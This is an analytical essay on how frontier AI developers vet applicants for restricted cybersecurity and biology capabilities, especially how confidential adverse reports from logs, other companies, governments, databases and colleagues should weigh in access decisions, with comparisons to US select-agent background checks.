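# Using confidential adverse information to decide who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities

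## How developers vet applicants for restricted AI capabilities

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, do not give every customer access to everything those models can do. Anyone with an account can get help with ordinary code or school biology, but automatic filters tend to catch requests for a working attack on a piece of software or for advanced help with a biological virus. The filters refuse these requests or pass them to a weaker model. A restricted capability is one that a developer blocks in this way for ordinary users. People who need one for their work can apply through an access programme, in which the developer checks applicants and gives those it approves a model with some of the filters relaxed. By late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were both running such programmes for cybersecurity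 and for biology.

Applicants supply most of what a developer examines, including passports, certificates and descriptions of their work. The developer may also have logs of earlier misuse, a warning from another AI company, government intelligence or an anonymous tip. Applicants may never see this material, in which case they cannot respond to it. It is hard to decide how much it should count against them, and developers' published rules barely address the question.

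### Why developers judge the person as well as the prompt

To prove that a flaw in a bank's login software matters, a penetration tester (someone an organisation pays to attack its own systems) writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. A thief writes the same exploit. If both ask an AI model for it, their prompts can be identical, because the bank's permission is recorded in a contract, not in the request. Either of them can also claim to have permission. The same problem arises in biology, where a vaccine designer and someone who wants to make a disease worse may both need to know how a virus evades the immune system.

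Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls, for 27 years. Automated testing tools had run a faulty line in the video software FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. It found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. Defenders can use these findings to patch software, but attackers who get them first can use them to break in.

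Developers keep improving the filters that screen prompts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced biology filters that fired 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions than those launched with its previous model, Fable 5. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters, though part of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for flaws. The filters still sent requests for penetration testing, exploit writing, the scanning of compiled programs, and life sciences research and development to other Claude models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* had explained that the company blocked professional biology and drug development queries because they were dual use, meaning that the same help can serve good or harmful ends. A better filter can distinguish a homework question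 from a research question, but it can't distinguish between researchers who ask the same thing.

Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only customers who have passed a check can use it.

A developer need not vet everyone who benefits from a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) identified direct access as the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. A customer who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less control over the model. Anthropic therefore let enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns findings and suggested fixes but offers no way to prompt the model. This somewhat reduces the need for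 vetting, but it does little for people whose job is to write attacks. They need direct access to the model, and they are also the applicants a developer has most reason to vet.

### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic's cyber programme grew out of a more restricted arrangement. In April 2026 the company kept Mythos Preview off general release and shared it with launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later said it wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became common or reached malicious actors.

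Vetting on that scale is easy in one respect, because a company as well known as Microsoft doesn't need its identity checked. But defenders' head start is temporary, and most of the world's defenders work for hospitals, utilities, small consultancies or themselves. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic launched an expanded programme and moved the Glasswing members into its top tier. The programme takes applications, so from then on Anthropic had to vet large numbers of applicants it didn't know.

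### The main programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, with stricter entry requirements at each higher tier. OpenAI's cyber programme, Daybreak, has two parts. Blue covers defensive work, and Red also covers authorised attacks. For biology, Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI has a similar scheme with an application form titled *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

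| Programme | Who may apply | What approval opens | Main entry requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking of flaws | Identity or business verification, description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | As above, plus proof of a real testing team, tighter security, background checks on staff |
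| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | As above, plus authority to test such systems and an account of what Red Team Access leaves blocked |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences professionals, with the first participants enrolled | Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development | None listed in the September announcement |
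| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work | Review of identity, use and risk; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Specialised cyber models, penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification, access controls |
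| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | General models for legitimate biological work | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply; a purpose that fits the institution's mission; attestations about insider risk |

Anthropic's cyber programme has three access tiers, and decisions take longer for the more powerful ones. The company aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although demand has made Red Team decisions slower. Specialized Access has no target time because Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Defense Access has no default limit on users, while Red Team Access allows up to 75 and Specialized Access up to 25. In those two tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that access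 while the rest of the review continues.

The evidence required for Red Team Access illustrates what a developer looks for when deciding whether to trust people who attack systems to test them. A testing firm needs only one strong credential in its own name: a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities; an accreditation such as CREST; or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. A smaller firm with none of these must instead provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, evidence that at least two of its testers hold recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's in-house team must show that its employer has a working security programme, for instance through a current ISO 27001 certificate,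 and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers sources that it can check for itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Applicants who meet these requirements may still be refused.

Both developers also impose security controls to keep access with the people they approved, since even an honest applicant may lose a password. These controls reveal almost nothing about whether an applicant should have access. Anthropic's Red Team applicants must attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, devices their organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and access keys replaced at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense tier will bar long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individual applicants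 to register a physical security key whose secret cannot leave the device.

OpenAI's two cyber tiers, Blue and Red, differ in the models they give access to and the work they cover. When the tiers launched, The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* described Blue as a way to use the flagship models with some of the controls off, and Red as the inner circle, with a security model of its own. According to OpenAI, Blue now relaxes refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, while Red relaxes refusals on both. Red organisations need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the latest specialised model. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though a few may hold it as an exception, and buying a contract does not guarantee a place.

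The biology schemes focus more on the institution than on the individual user. OpenAI requires the applicant organisation to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews and the separation of sensitive duties, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI directs applicants whose frontier life sciences research needs its most capable biology models to a separate route, GPT-Rosalind. Another OpenAI scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have a service agreement. It permits more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything to do with weapons.

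Anthropic developed its life sciences programme with the US government. At the September launch, Anthropic limited all access to Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

### Four different checks

People often speak of "verifying" an applicant as if it were one act. It is at least four.

To check identity, developers verify that applicants are who they say they are. Anthropic may ask an individual for a physical passport or similar document and a live selfie; a company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Developers also check affiliation, the link between the person and the organisation. Anthropic accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its account, and OpenAI's biology form requires proof that the applicant has authority to apply for the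 others. To check purpose, developers assess whether the stated work is real, permitted and plausible for this applicant, using evidence such as client contracts and test reports. These first three checks are a version of what banks call "know your customer", or KYC, which means checking who a customer is and whether the customer's stated purpose makes sense.

The fourth check, adverse history, covers anything in the applicant's past that points to danger. Applicants are responsible for supporting their claims about identity, affiliation and purpose, and for filling any gaps in the evidence. But the developer has to look for adverse history itself, because applicants have every reason to leave it out, and usually there is nothing to find.

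An applicant's credentials and past conduct don't always match. A certified tester at a registered firm with genuine clients may also sell stolen logins, and should fail the check on past conduct despite passing the other three. A self-taught researcher with no certificates or employer may have a clean record. A developer that doesn't keep the checks separate will tend to judge the tester safe and the researcher suspicious because the tester has the longer file.

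The published criteria cover the first three checks in great detail, down to the age of a business registration and the model of a security key, but they cover adverse history only briefly. Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized applicants to attest that they carry out background checks, but it does not specify what a check should look for or which findings should keep a person off the team. The employer runs the checks, and Anthropic has only the employer's word that they take place. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That rule covers conduct Anthropic can observe itself, mostly after approval.

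OpenAI decides who gets access to Daybreak based on identity, intended use, the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and "risk considerations", among other factors. It does not define that last phrase, which could cover an applicant's record with other developers, their nationality or a news story, or may not concern the applicant personally. In biology, OpenAI asks organisations for background checks on staff "where appropriate". For its special access scheme, it weighs a range of "governance and safety indicators" and gives biosafety and security controls as examples.

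Anthropic does not describe what US government officials contribute to a Specialized Access review, which is its most important omission. They might only confirm that a company tests power grids. They might also pass on intelligence about its staff, or recommend refusal without giving evidence. In that last case, even the developer would not know what the applicant had supposedly done.

This silence could mean that developers do little to look into applicants' pasts, or that they do a good deal and keep it to themselves. There is a respectable argument for keeping it private, because criminals who know which warning signs lead to refusal can avoid showing them. Publishing that a recent CVE credit counts in an applicant's favour carries little risk, since a criminal would still have to earn one. But the argument is stronger for hiding how developers detect misconduct than for hiding the grounds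 for their decisions. A developer could announce that confirmed misuse of another company's model may bar an applicant without revealing how anyone confirms it. Honest applicants would then at least know what kind of past matters.

Developers would benefit from knowing why an applicant lost access elsewhere, because adverse records can mislead. An entry might read, in full, "lost access to Daybreak". The user may have attacked a hospital, but OpenAI tells its customers that people can also lose individual access because they turned off a security setting or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. OpenAI once removed access from a number of individual Blue accounts after a technical fault in its own verification process, then apologised and asked the users to apply again. Another developer that saw only the short entry could not tell which of these had happened.

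### What makes an adverse report confidential

An adverse report is any information suggesting that an applicant should not be trusted with access. It can be public, such as a conviction in open court. An adverse report is confidential if the developer withholds its content, source or existence from the applicant. Such reports can come from the developer's own records. Anthropic, for example, requires data retention for its cyber programme, with exceptions for some organisations, and by default requires human review of automated safety flags. A developer's note that a user's prompts looked like preparation for an attack becomes a confidential adverse report when the developer relies on it without telling the user.

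The three kinds of withholding do different damage. Suppose, for example, that a two-person testing firm applies for access to exploit development. Another AI company has told the developer that one of the testers used its model in March to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The report is accurate but omits that a client had hired the firm to stage a ransomware drill.

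If the developer withholds the content of the complaint, it tells the firm only that another AI company has complained about one of the testers. The tester then knows whom to contact but not what to explain. The firm can submit every contract from the past year in the hope that one of them addresses the complaint. A developer might withhold the details because they would expose how the other company detects misuse.

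Consider a firm that was reported for ransomware it used in a drill. If the developer describes the ransomware and the month but withholds only the source, the firm is much better off than if the developer withheld the allegation too, because it can respond with the contract for the drill. However, the firm cannot challenge the reporter's reliability. This hardly matters when both sides agree on the facts and dispute only their meaning, but it matters a great deal when the report is false, because a rival's grudge may be the whole explanation. Developers usually withhold a source to protect an informant from retaliation or to keep a promise.

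If the developer does not disclose that the report exists, the firm learns only that it was rejected. It will probably assume that its credentials were too weak, spend money on better ones, and apply again without knowing that the same objection remains. This can happen at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic recommends that people reapply if they can supply stronger evidence, which is good advice for most applicants but does not help this firm. OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a failed verification. Hiding even the report's existence can be justified, however, because a notice might alert someone whom the police are still investigating.

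In practice, it is hard to keep a report's source, content, and existence confidential independently of one another. A report that quotes a private conversation identifies the other person in it, so a developer that wants to protect the source may have to withhold the content too. A developer that hides the existence of a report must also hide its source and content.

May a confidential adverse report decide an application, and if so, under what conditions? A report decides an application when the outcome would have been different without it. This question is narrower than whether a developer may look at such reports at all. A developer can also respond to a warning by asking more questions, offering a lower tier of access, or watching the account more closely. An applicant can accept those results more easily than an unexplained refusal.

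Forbidding developers to refuse access because of a confidential report works poorly, and so does always allowing it. Under a ban, a developer that has a credible warning that a testing firm is a front for a ransomware gang, but cannot reveal the warning, must still give the firm the tools. The gang's future victims, who have no say in the application, are then harmed. If such refusals are always allowed, anyone able to send a plausible message can keep a competitor, a former employee or an unwelcome critic away from tools that their whole profession is coming to depend on, and the person refused may never learn about the message.

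## Where negative reports about applicants come from

A negative report about an applicant can come from the developer's own logs, another AI company, a government office, a commercial database or one of the applicant's coworkers. The source largely determines what information the report could be based on and which mistakes it is likely to contain.

### The developer's own logs

A developer that stores its customers' conversations can read their requests in order, with the model's answers. Several weeks of requests may reveal a plan that no single message would. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people the company caught abusing Claude, including a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters. This person had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and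 $5,000 from them, so either company might have given the person a good reference.

Monitoring usually begins with software, which sometimes flags honest people. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, automatic safeguards look for suspicious activity, and OpenAI may suspend access to its cyber models once the signs pass a threshold. The company warns that it is still calibrating these safeguards and that they will occasionally flag legitimate security research. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access because of one person's prompts, which would leave everyone in it with a suspension on file.

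A log also identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. In one of the intrusions Anthropic investigated, hackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Logs of those attacks would point to the company whose key was stolen. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers used a single account. Some people don't know they are using Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers believed they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi.

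Investigators try to identify the people behind accounts by linking accounts together, which introduces its own errors. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. Whoever used those eight may well have belonged to the group, but "had an account linked to a weapons project" is a much weaker claim than "wrote weapons software", and someone writing a short note for a file can easily replace the weaker claim with the stronger one.

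Logs also miss guilty people, so a clean log is fairly weak evidence that an applicant is safe. A developer can't review conversations it has agreed not to keep, and some requests look ordinary when read one at a time. For example, Anthropic found a Russian procurement manager who was sourcing restricted goods largely through price enquiries and tender documents.

Anyone who can use an applicant's login can plant evidence in a record of their prompts. A resentful colleague could type a series of incriminating prompts in ten minutes at an unlocked laptop. Developers usually keep these records secret to protect their detection methods. That reason is weaker for the conversation itself, because the applicant wrote it if the developer has identified the right person.

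### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The cases show how an adverse report arises, and how much can remain unknown after a developer has investigated, banned the user and warned others.

The first began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The research would change how well the virus spreads and evades the immune system, so it is gain-of-function research, which is dual use.

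The filter had already stopped Claude from helping, but Anthropic's staff looked further because the application described the researchers as civilians while placing the work at a military research institute. They traced the request to a service whose users included dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the service and sent its findings to the affected AI companies and to government authorities. The operator returned within days. Later drafts of the research described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, which might have been accurate or just a more acceptable description. Anthropic inferred only that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

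In the second case, a researcher with a credible institutional background exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that the plan was at a very early stage and that Claude's help had been mainly clerical. Anthropic thought the group probably had samples of the virus, but based this on the labels and descriptions in the researcher's data.

The third was another grant application, for work at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research aimed to understand how the viruses disable immune defences, with an explicit focus on weakening the viruses. Anthropic's filters allowed it, but the company still considered the case worth reporting because the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. This application came from the account with more than a dozen customers behind it.

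The remaining two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One was looking for new painkillers and antidepressants, but had also collected molecules of a type that can paralyse. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in quarterly progress reports vague. Someone hiding a weapon would do that, but so might a scientist who didn't want a rival group to get the same results first.

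Anthropic describes all these people as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their institutions, countries, and the specific agents and techniques, saying that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It also noted that researchers may not know what their own work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An adjudicator (the person or panel that decides an application) could correctly conclude that such a scientist is honest and still have reason to refuse the application.

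In both toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the user because they were in a country it does not serve. One of the two might later move to an American university and apply for access to a biology model. A record that reads "toxin researcher, banned by Anthropic, May 2026" would be true, but most people would take it to mean that Anthropic had caught someone making a poison.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. So even where Anthropic had most reason to look, the typical scientist was doing nothing alarming. That is easily lost when the finding is repeated. In the CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) wrote of about 35 efforts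 "with potentially concerning activity". Anthropic used that phrase to describe its findings more broadly, in the sentence before it introduced the search. Anyone who passes on McPhillips's sentence alone makes all 35 efforts sound suspicious, although most were ordinary.

### What developers tell each other

When the report came out, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that Anthropic was urging governments and its competitors to identify and prevent similar abuse. Competitors already had a formal way to exchange warnings. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

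- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. The examples include "potential threat actors", methods of attack and technical traces that attackers leave.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

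Most of this information has nothing to do with vetting applicants. For example, a company can warn its competitors about a new jailbreak without saying who used it. Reports about people would mainly fall under the category of threats.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared information in all three categories. It mentioned security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gave no number for reports about people. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership. Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum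 to detect Chinese competitors harvesting their models' answers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* said such exchanges remained limited because companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits members to nine kinds of use for the information they receive, such as model testing, safety research and better detection of misuse. Vetting applicants is not on the list, but "threat actor profiling" is, provided that the purpose is safety or security. The forum has published nothing that settles whether a member may use the information to refuse an applicant. A developer could argue that refusing a known attacker is what such a profile is for. An applicant's lawyer could answer that the members would have listed access decisions if they had wanted to allow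 them.

The public rules cover individuals, but only in general terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, most shared material is technical, but it may in limited circumstances include online identifiers, information about prompts and answers, and the times of suspected misuse. People may ask the forum to show them their data, correct it or delete it. The forum may decline if, for example, disclosure would affect another person's rights, deletion would conflict with a legal or business obligation, or it cannot confirm that the data belong to the person asking. Someone whose entry consists of a username and some prompts could have trouble proving that the data are theirs. Europeans have further rights, including the right to object and to complain to a regulator.

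No public rule sets a fixed expiry date, and the forum keeps personal data for as long as its purposes require. The forum does not promise in the notice to tell people that a member has shared information about them, or to send a correction to the companies that already have the original. A person would have to guess that an entry existed and persuade the forum to fix it, and the six companies might still not learn of the correction.

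Developers can also warn each other directly, as Anthropic did after the chikungunya case. Either way, the recipient usually gets a conclusion and perhaps an excerpt, without the weeks of conversation behind them. Developers also have an incentive to send too many warnings. If a developer reports an innocent user, the harm falls on someone else, whereas staying silent about a real attacker could be very embarrassing for the developer. Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, told a congressional subcommittee that sharing should favour "signal rather than volume" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole was worried about important warnings getting lost, but a higher standard for sending reports would also protect applicants.

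Developers that report applicants may also have a commercial interest in doing so. In its September report, Anthropic accuses four competitors, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, of copying its models. The accusations are detailed, but a developer that receives a similar warning about an engineer from one of these companies should know that the sender has something to gain. Developers keep such reports secret to protect their detection methods and their other customers' privacy, and because what they share through the forum carries confidentiality obligations.

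### Governments and the police

Intelligence agencies and police forces can learn things that prompts would not reveal, such as who is paying an applicant, or that a testing firm shares an address with a gang under investigation. The US government has begun to offer AI companies some of what it knows. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Just Security, the White House promised to tell them about foreign campaigns to copy their models, including the "actors involved". In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and "assisting with personnel vetting". This probably means vetting the companies' own employees, since the passage aims to help companies secure their technology. The memorandum neither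 provides for nor rules out help with vetting customers.

Information also flows from developers to the government. Meserole testified that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government. This creates a risk of false confirmation. A developer might tell an agency about a suspicious user, and the agency might include that user in a warning to the whole industry. The warning would look to the developer like official support for its suspicion, even though the agency had only repeated it.

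Government reports can contain ordinary mistakes. An official may confuse two people with the same name, or hear that a suspect once worked at a laboratory and treat everyone who worked there as a suspect. A police request for someone's account records may mean only that the person was a witness. These errors last longer than they would elsewhere because so few people are allowed to see the evidence.

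Some governments also have reasons to lie. Anthropic found people using Claude to build surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. A state that monitors its critics this way might also falsely tell a foreign AI company that one of them is a criminal hacker. Informants may make accusations in exchange for money or leniency, and the agency that passes on their claims may not disclose the deal.

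The case for secrecy is often strongest when a report comes from a government official. Disclosure can endanger an informant, reveal an intercepted channel or warn a suspect before an arrest, and the law generally restricts classified material to people with clearance. The developer often can't see the evidence either, so it has to decide how much to trust the official.

A government can publish a blacklist while keeping the evidence behind it secret. The US government adds companies to its export blacklist, the Entity List, based on undisclosed files that often include classified intelligence. A listed company at least knows that it is on the list. A bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026 would go further by requiring recurring reports to Congress and a public list of attackers who copy American AI models. Just Security expects these requirements to make part of the government's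 internal work public.

### Commercial screening databases

Banks have long bought access to databases, such as World-Check, that gather sanctions lists, court records and news stories into searchable profiles. A single search would let an AI developer check sources in many countries and languages that its own staff could not cover. It is unclear from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published criteria whether either company uses such a database to screen applicants.

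A database of this kind contains only what someone has already published or filed, so it has no adverse information about an attacker who has never been caught. It can also attach other people's records to an applicant with a common name. Newspapers are more likely to cover arrests than acquittals, so an old accusation can stay in a profile long after a court has rejected it. An applicant's enemy can also pay for a hostile article on an obscure website and wait for a database to pick it up.

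Database vendors may forbid their customers from showing a profile to the person it describes, because they sell the profiles. Of all these sources, vendors have the weakest reason for secrecy. The underlying court records and articles are usually public, so a developer can look them up, confirm that they concern the right person, and ask the applicant about them without mentioning the database.

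### Colleagues and employers

Someone who works with an applicant may know things that aren't in any log or database, such as that a client never agreed to a test, that a colleague has talked about revenge, or that a laboratory's real project differs from the one on the form. Employers are also well placed to confirm an innocent explanation. For the tester with the ransomware complaint, one email to the client who ordered the drill might be enough.

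Workplace tips often mix observation with guesswork. A colleague may truthfully report seeing ransomware on a tester's screen without knowing that a client had paid for the test. Deadlines make this worse. OpenAI's 24-hour limit for reporting suspected misuse in biology makes sense when the danger might be real and urgent, but it leaves little time to find out whether it is. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that deadlines for reporting incidents to governments can produce premature and unreliable reports if they assume a finished investigation. A developer should expect the first tip to be incomplete and ask for a second report once the organisation has investigated.

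Tipsters may also have a grudge. A former business partner might want to damage a testing firm, or an employer might want to punish an employee who complained about safety. Anonymity encourages such reports, but it also encourages accurate ones from junior researchers who are afraid of a powerful supervisor. The developer can reduce the problem by learning the tipster's name and keeping it from the applicant. It can then ask how the tipster knows and whether the tipster has quarrelled with the applicant.

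The details in a tip can still reveal who sent it, especially when only two or three people could have known them. Before withholding those details, the developer should check whether another source can establish the same facts.

### What to record about each report

By the time a report reaches the adjudicator, it may have passed through several organisations and lost much of its context. The adjudicator needs a short record of where the report came from and what has happened to it since. The example below is a hypothetical record for the ransomware complaint, written before anyone has asked the firm about it.

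| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | Who first observed the conduct, and any interest they have in the outcome | Another AI company's monitoring team; no known dispute with the firm |
| Date | When the conduct took place and when the report arrived | Prompts in March, report in June |
| First-hand or relayed | What the originator saw, what it inferred, and who passed the report on | Saw the prompts; inferred a criminal purpose; sent a summary directly |
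| Identity match | How someone connected the conduct with this applicant | Same work email address; nobody has checked who was logged in |
| Corroboration | Evidence from a separate observation | None; a second company's warning repeats the first |
| Reason for secrecy | What harm disclosure would do, and which details would do it | The full prompts could expose a detection method; the month and the word "ransomware" would not |
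| Expiry date | When the report stops counting unless someone renews it | The following March |

The record shows that the other company observed the prompts but only inferred their purpose, which is the whole dispute. The adjudicator can also see from the entry on secrecy that the developer can safely ask the firm whether it worked on ransomware in March.

Some originators will insist on remaining anonymous even to the adjudicator. Someone else at the developer should then know who they are and fill in the rest of the record. Otherwise nobody can tell whether two reports came from the same person, or go back to the originator when new facts emerge. The record should also give a more specific reason for secrecy than "confidential", so that the adjudicator can work out what the applicant could safely be told.

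The expiry date should depend on what the report establishes. An alert that no human has reviewed might lapse after a few months, while solid evidence that someone sold stolen logins could reasonably count for years. The period should run from the conduct, or from the last time someone confirmed it, never from the day a new company received the report. If a developer shares a report without its expiry date, the period can restart each time the report changes hands.

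## Choosing between fixed bars, institutional vouching and case-by-case judgement

With a record like this, an adjudicator can work out how far to trust a report. The adjudicator also needs to know what conduct disqualifies an applicant, and the developer has to decide that before the first application arrives. It could publish a list of disqualifying facts, such as a conviction for hacking. It could rely on the applicant's university or employer to vouch for them. Or its own staff could judge each applicant individually on all the information available.

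People who control access to dangerous biology have experience with all of these approaches. American laboratories that handle the worst pathogens must apply a fixed list of bars to access, and some also make their own, much broader judgement of each worker's character. Companies that make DNA to order judge the buyer and the order together.

### Fixed bars: the FBI's check on laboratory staff

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. Congress responded with a law on who may handle "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list that includes anthrax and Ebola. Until then, fewer than half of the country's laboratories ran background checks on staff with access to these agents. Fewer than one in five state and university laboratories did, according to the Justice Department Inspector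 General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005).

Under the law, a laboratory first decides who needs access and submits their names. Each person fills in a form and provides fingerprints. The FBI then carries out a security risk assessment, which is a search of criminal, immigration, military, mental health and counterterrorism records. It looks only for the grounds for refusal that Congress wrote into the law. The FBI sends the result to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, which makes the decision. FBI staff don't interview the applicant, call referees or read credit reports, all of which are routine in an investigation for a Top Secret clearance.

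The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* obliges officials to refuse any "restricted person". In outline, this means anyone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses controlled drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a legal finding of mental incapacity, or a past commitment to a mental institution
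- is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident
- acts for the government of such a country
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation

Applicants can read this list and know in advance whether it applies to them. Most of the facts it relies on come from courts and public agencies, so an applicant can dispute a mistake with documents. The FBI's staff have little discretion, which leaves little room for favouritism, and they usually finish a check within 45 days.

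By the end of 2004 the FBI had completed 12,982 assessments. It cancelled 1,080 of these because someone had withdrawn the request, cleared 11,830 people and restricted 72, about one in 165 of those it decided. Felony convictions were by far the most common ground, with 53 cases. Refusals are still rare. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 17 in 2023, and its report for 2024 gives 18, at a time when 8,902 people had active assessments. (Many of those 8,902 had applied in earlier years, so the two numbers don't give a refusal rate.)

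An AI developer that refuses one applicant in a hundred learns very little from that rate about whether its vetting works. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, took the low refusal rate for access to select agents as a sign that laboratories weed out unsuitable people before they apply, or that the prospect of an FBI check deters them. Both explanations are plausible, but the rate would also be low if hardly any applicants were dangerous, or if the check missed most of those who were.

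The list is also crude. The conviction bar has no time limit and does not distinguish between crimes, so a tax fraud from 1985 counts as much as a recent poisoning. Applicants can remove the bar by persuading a state to expunge the conviction, but this doesn't make them any safer.

### Refusal on suspicion

Congress also wrote a second list, which requires no conviction. It covers anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency "reasonably" suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The suspicion can rest on files the applicant will never see, because the FBI's search includes classified databases at its headquarters.

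Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a restricted person's access "will be denied", but officials have discretion over a suspected person, whose access "may be denied, limited, or revoked". Officials may also refuse anyone if that is "necessary to protect public health and safety", so the grounds for refusal are much broader than the list of restricted persons suggests.

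At first the FBI rarely used the suspicion categories. Of the 72 people it restricted by the end of 2004, it classified one as an agent of a foreign power and none as connected with terrorism. The grounds most likely to depend on secret evidence therefore decided roughly one application in 12,000, which shows that a scheme can allow such evidence to decide a case and still rarely depend on it.

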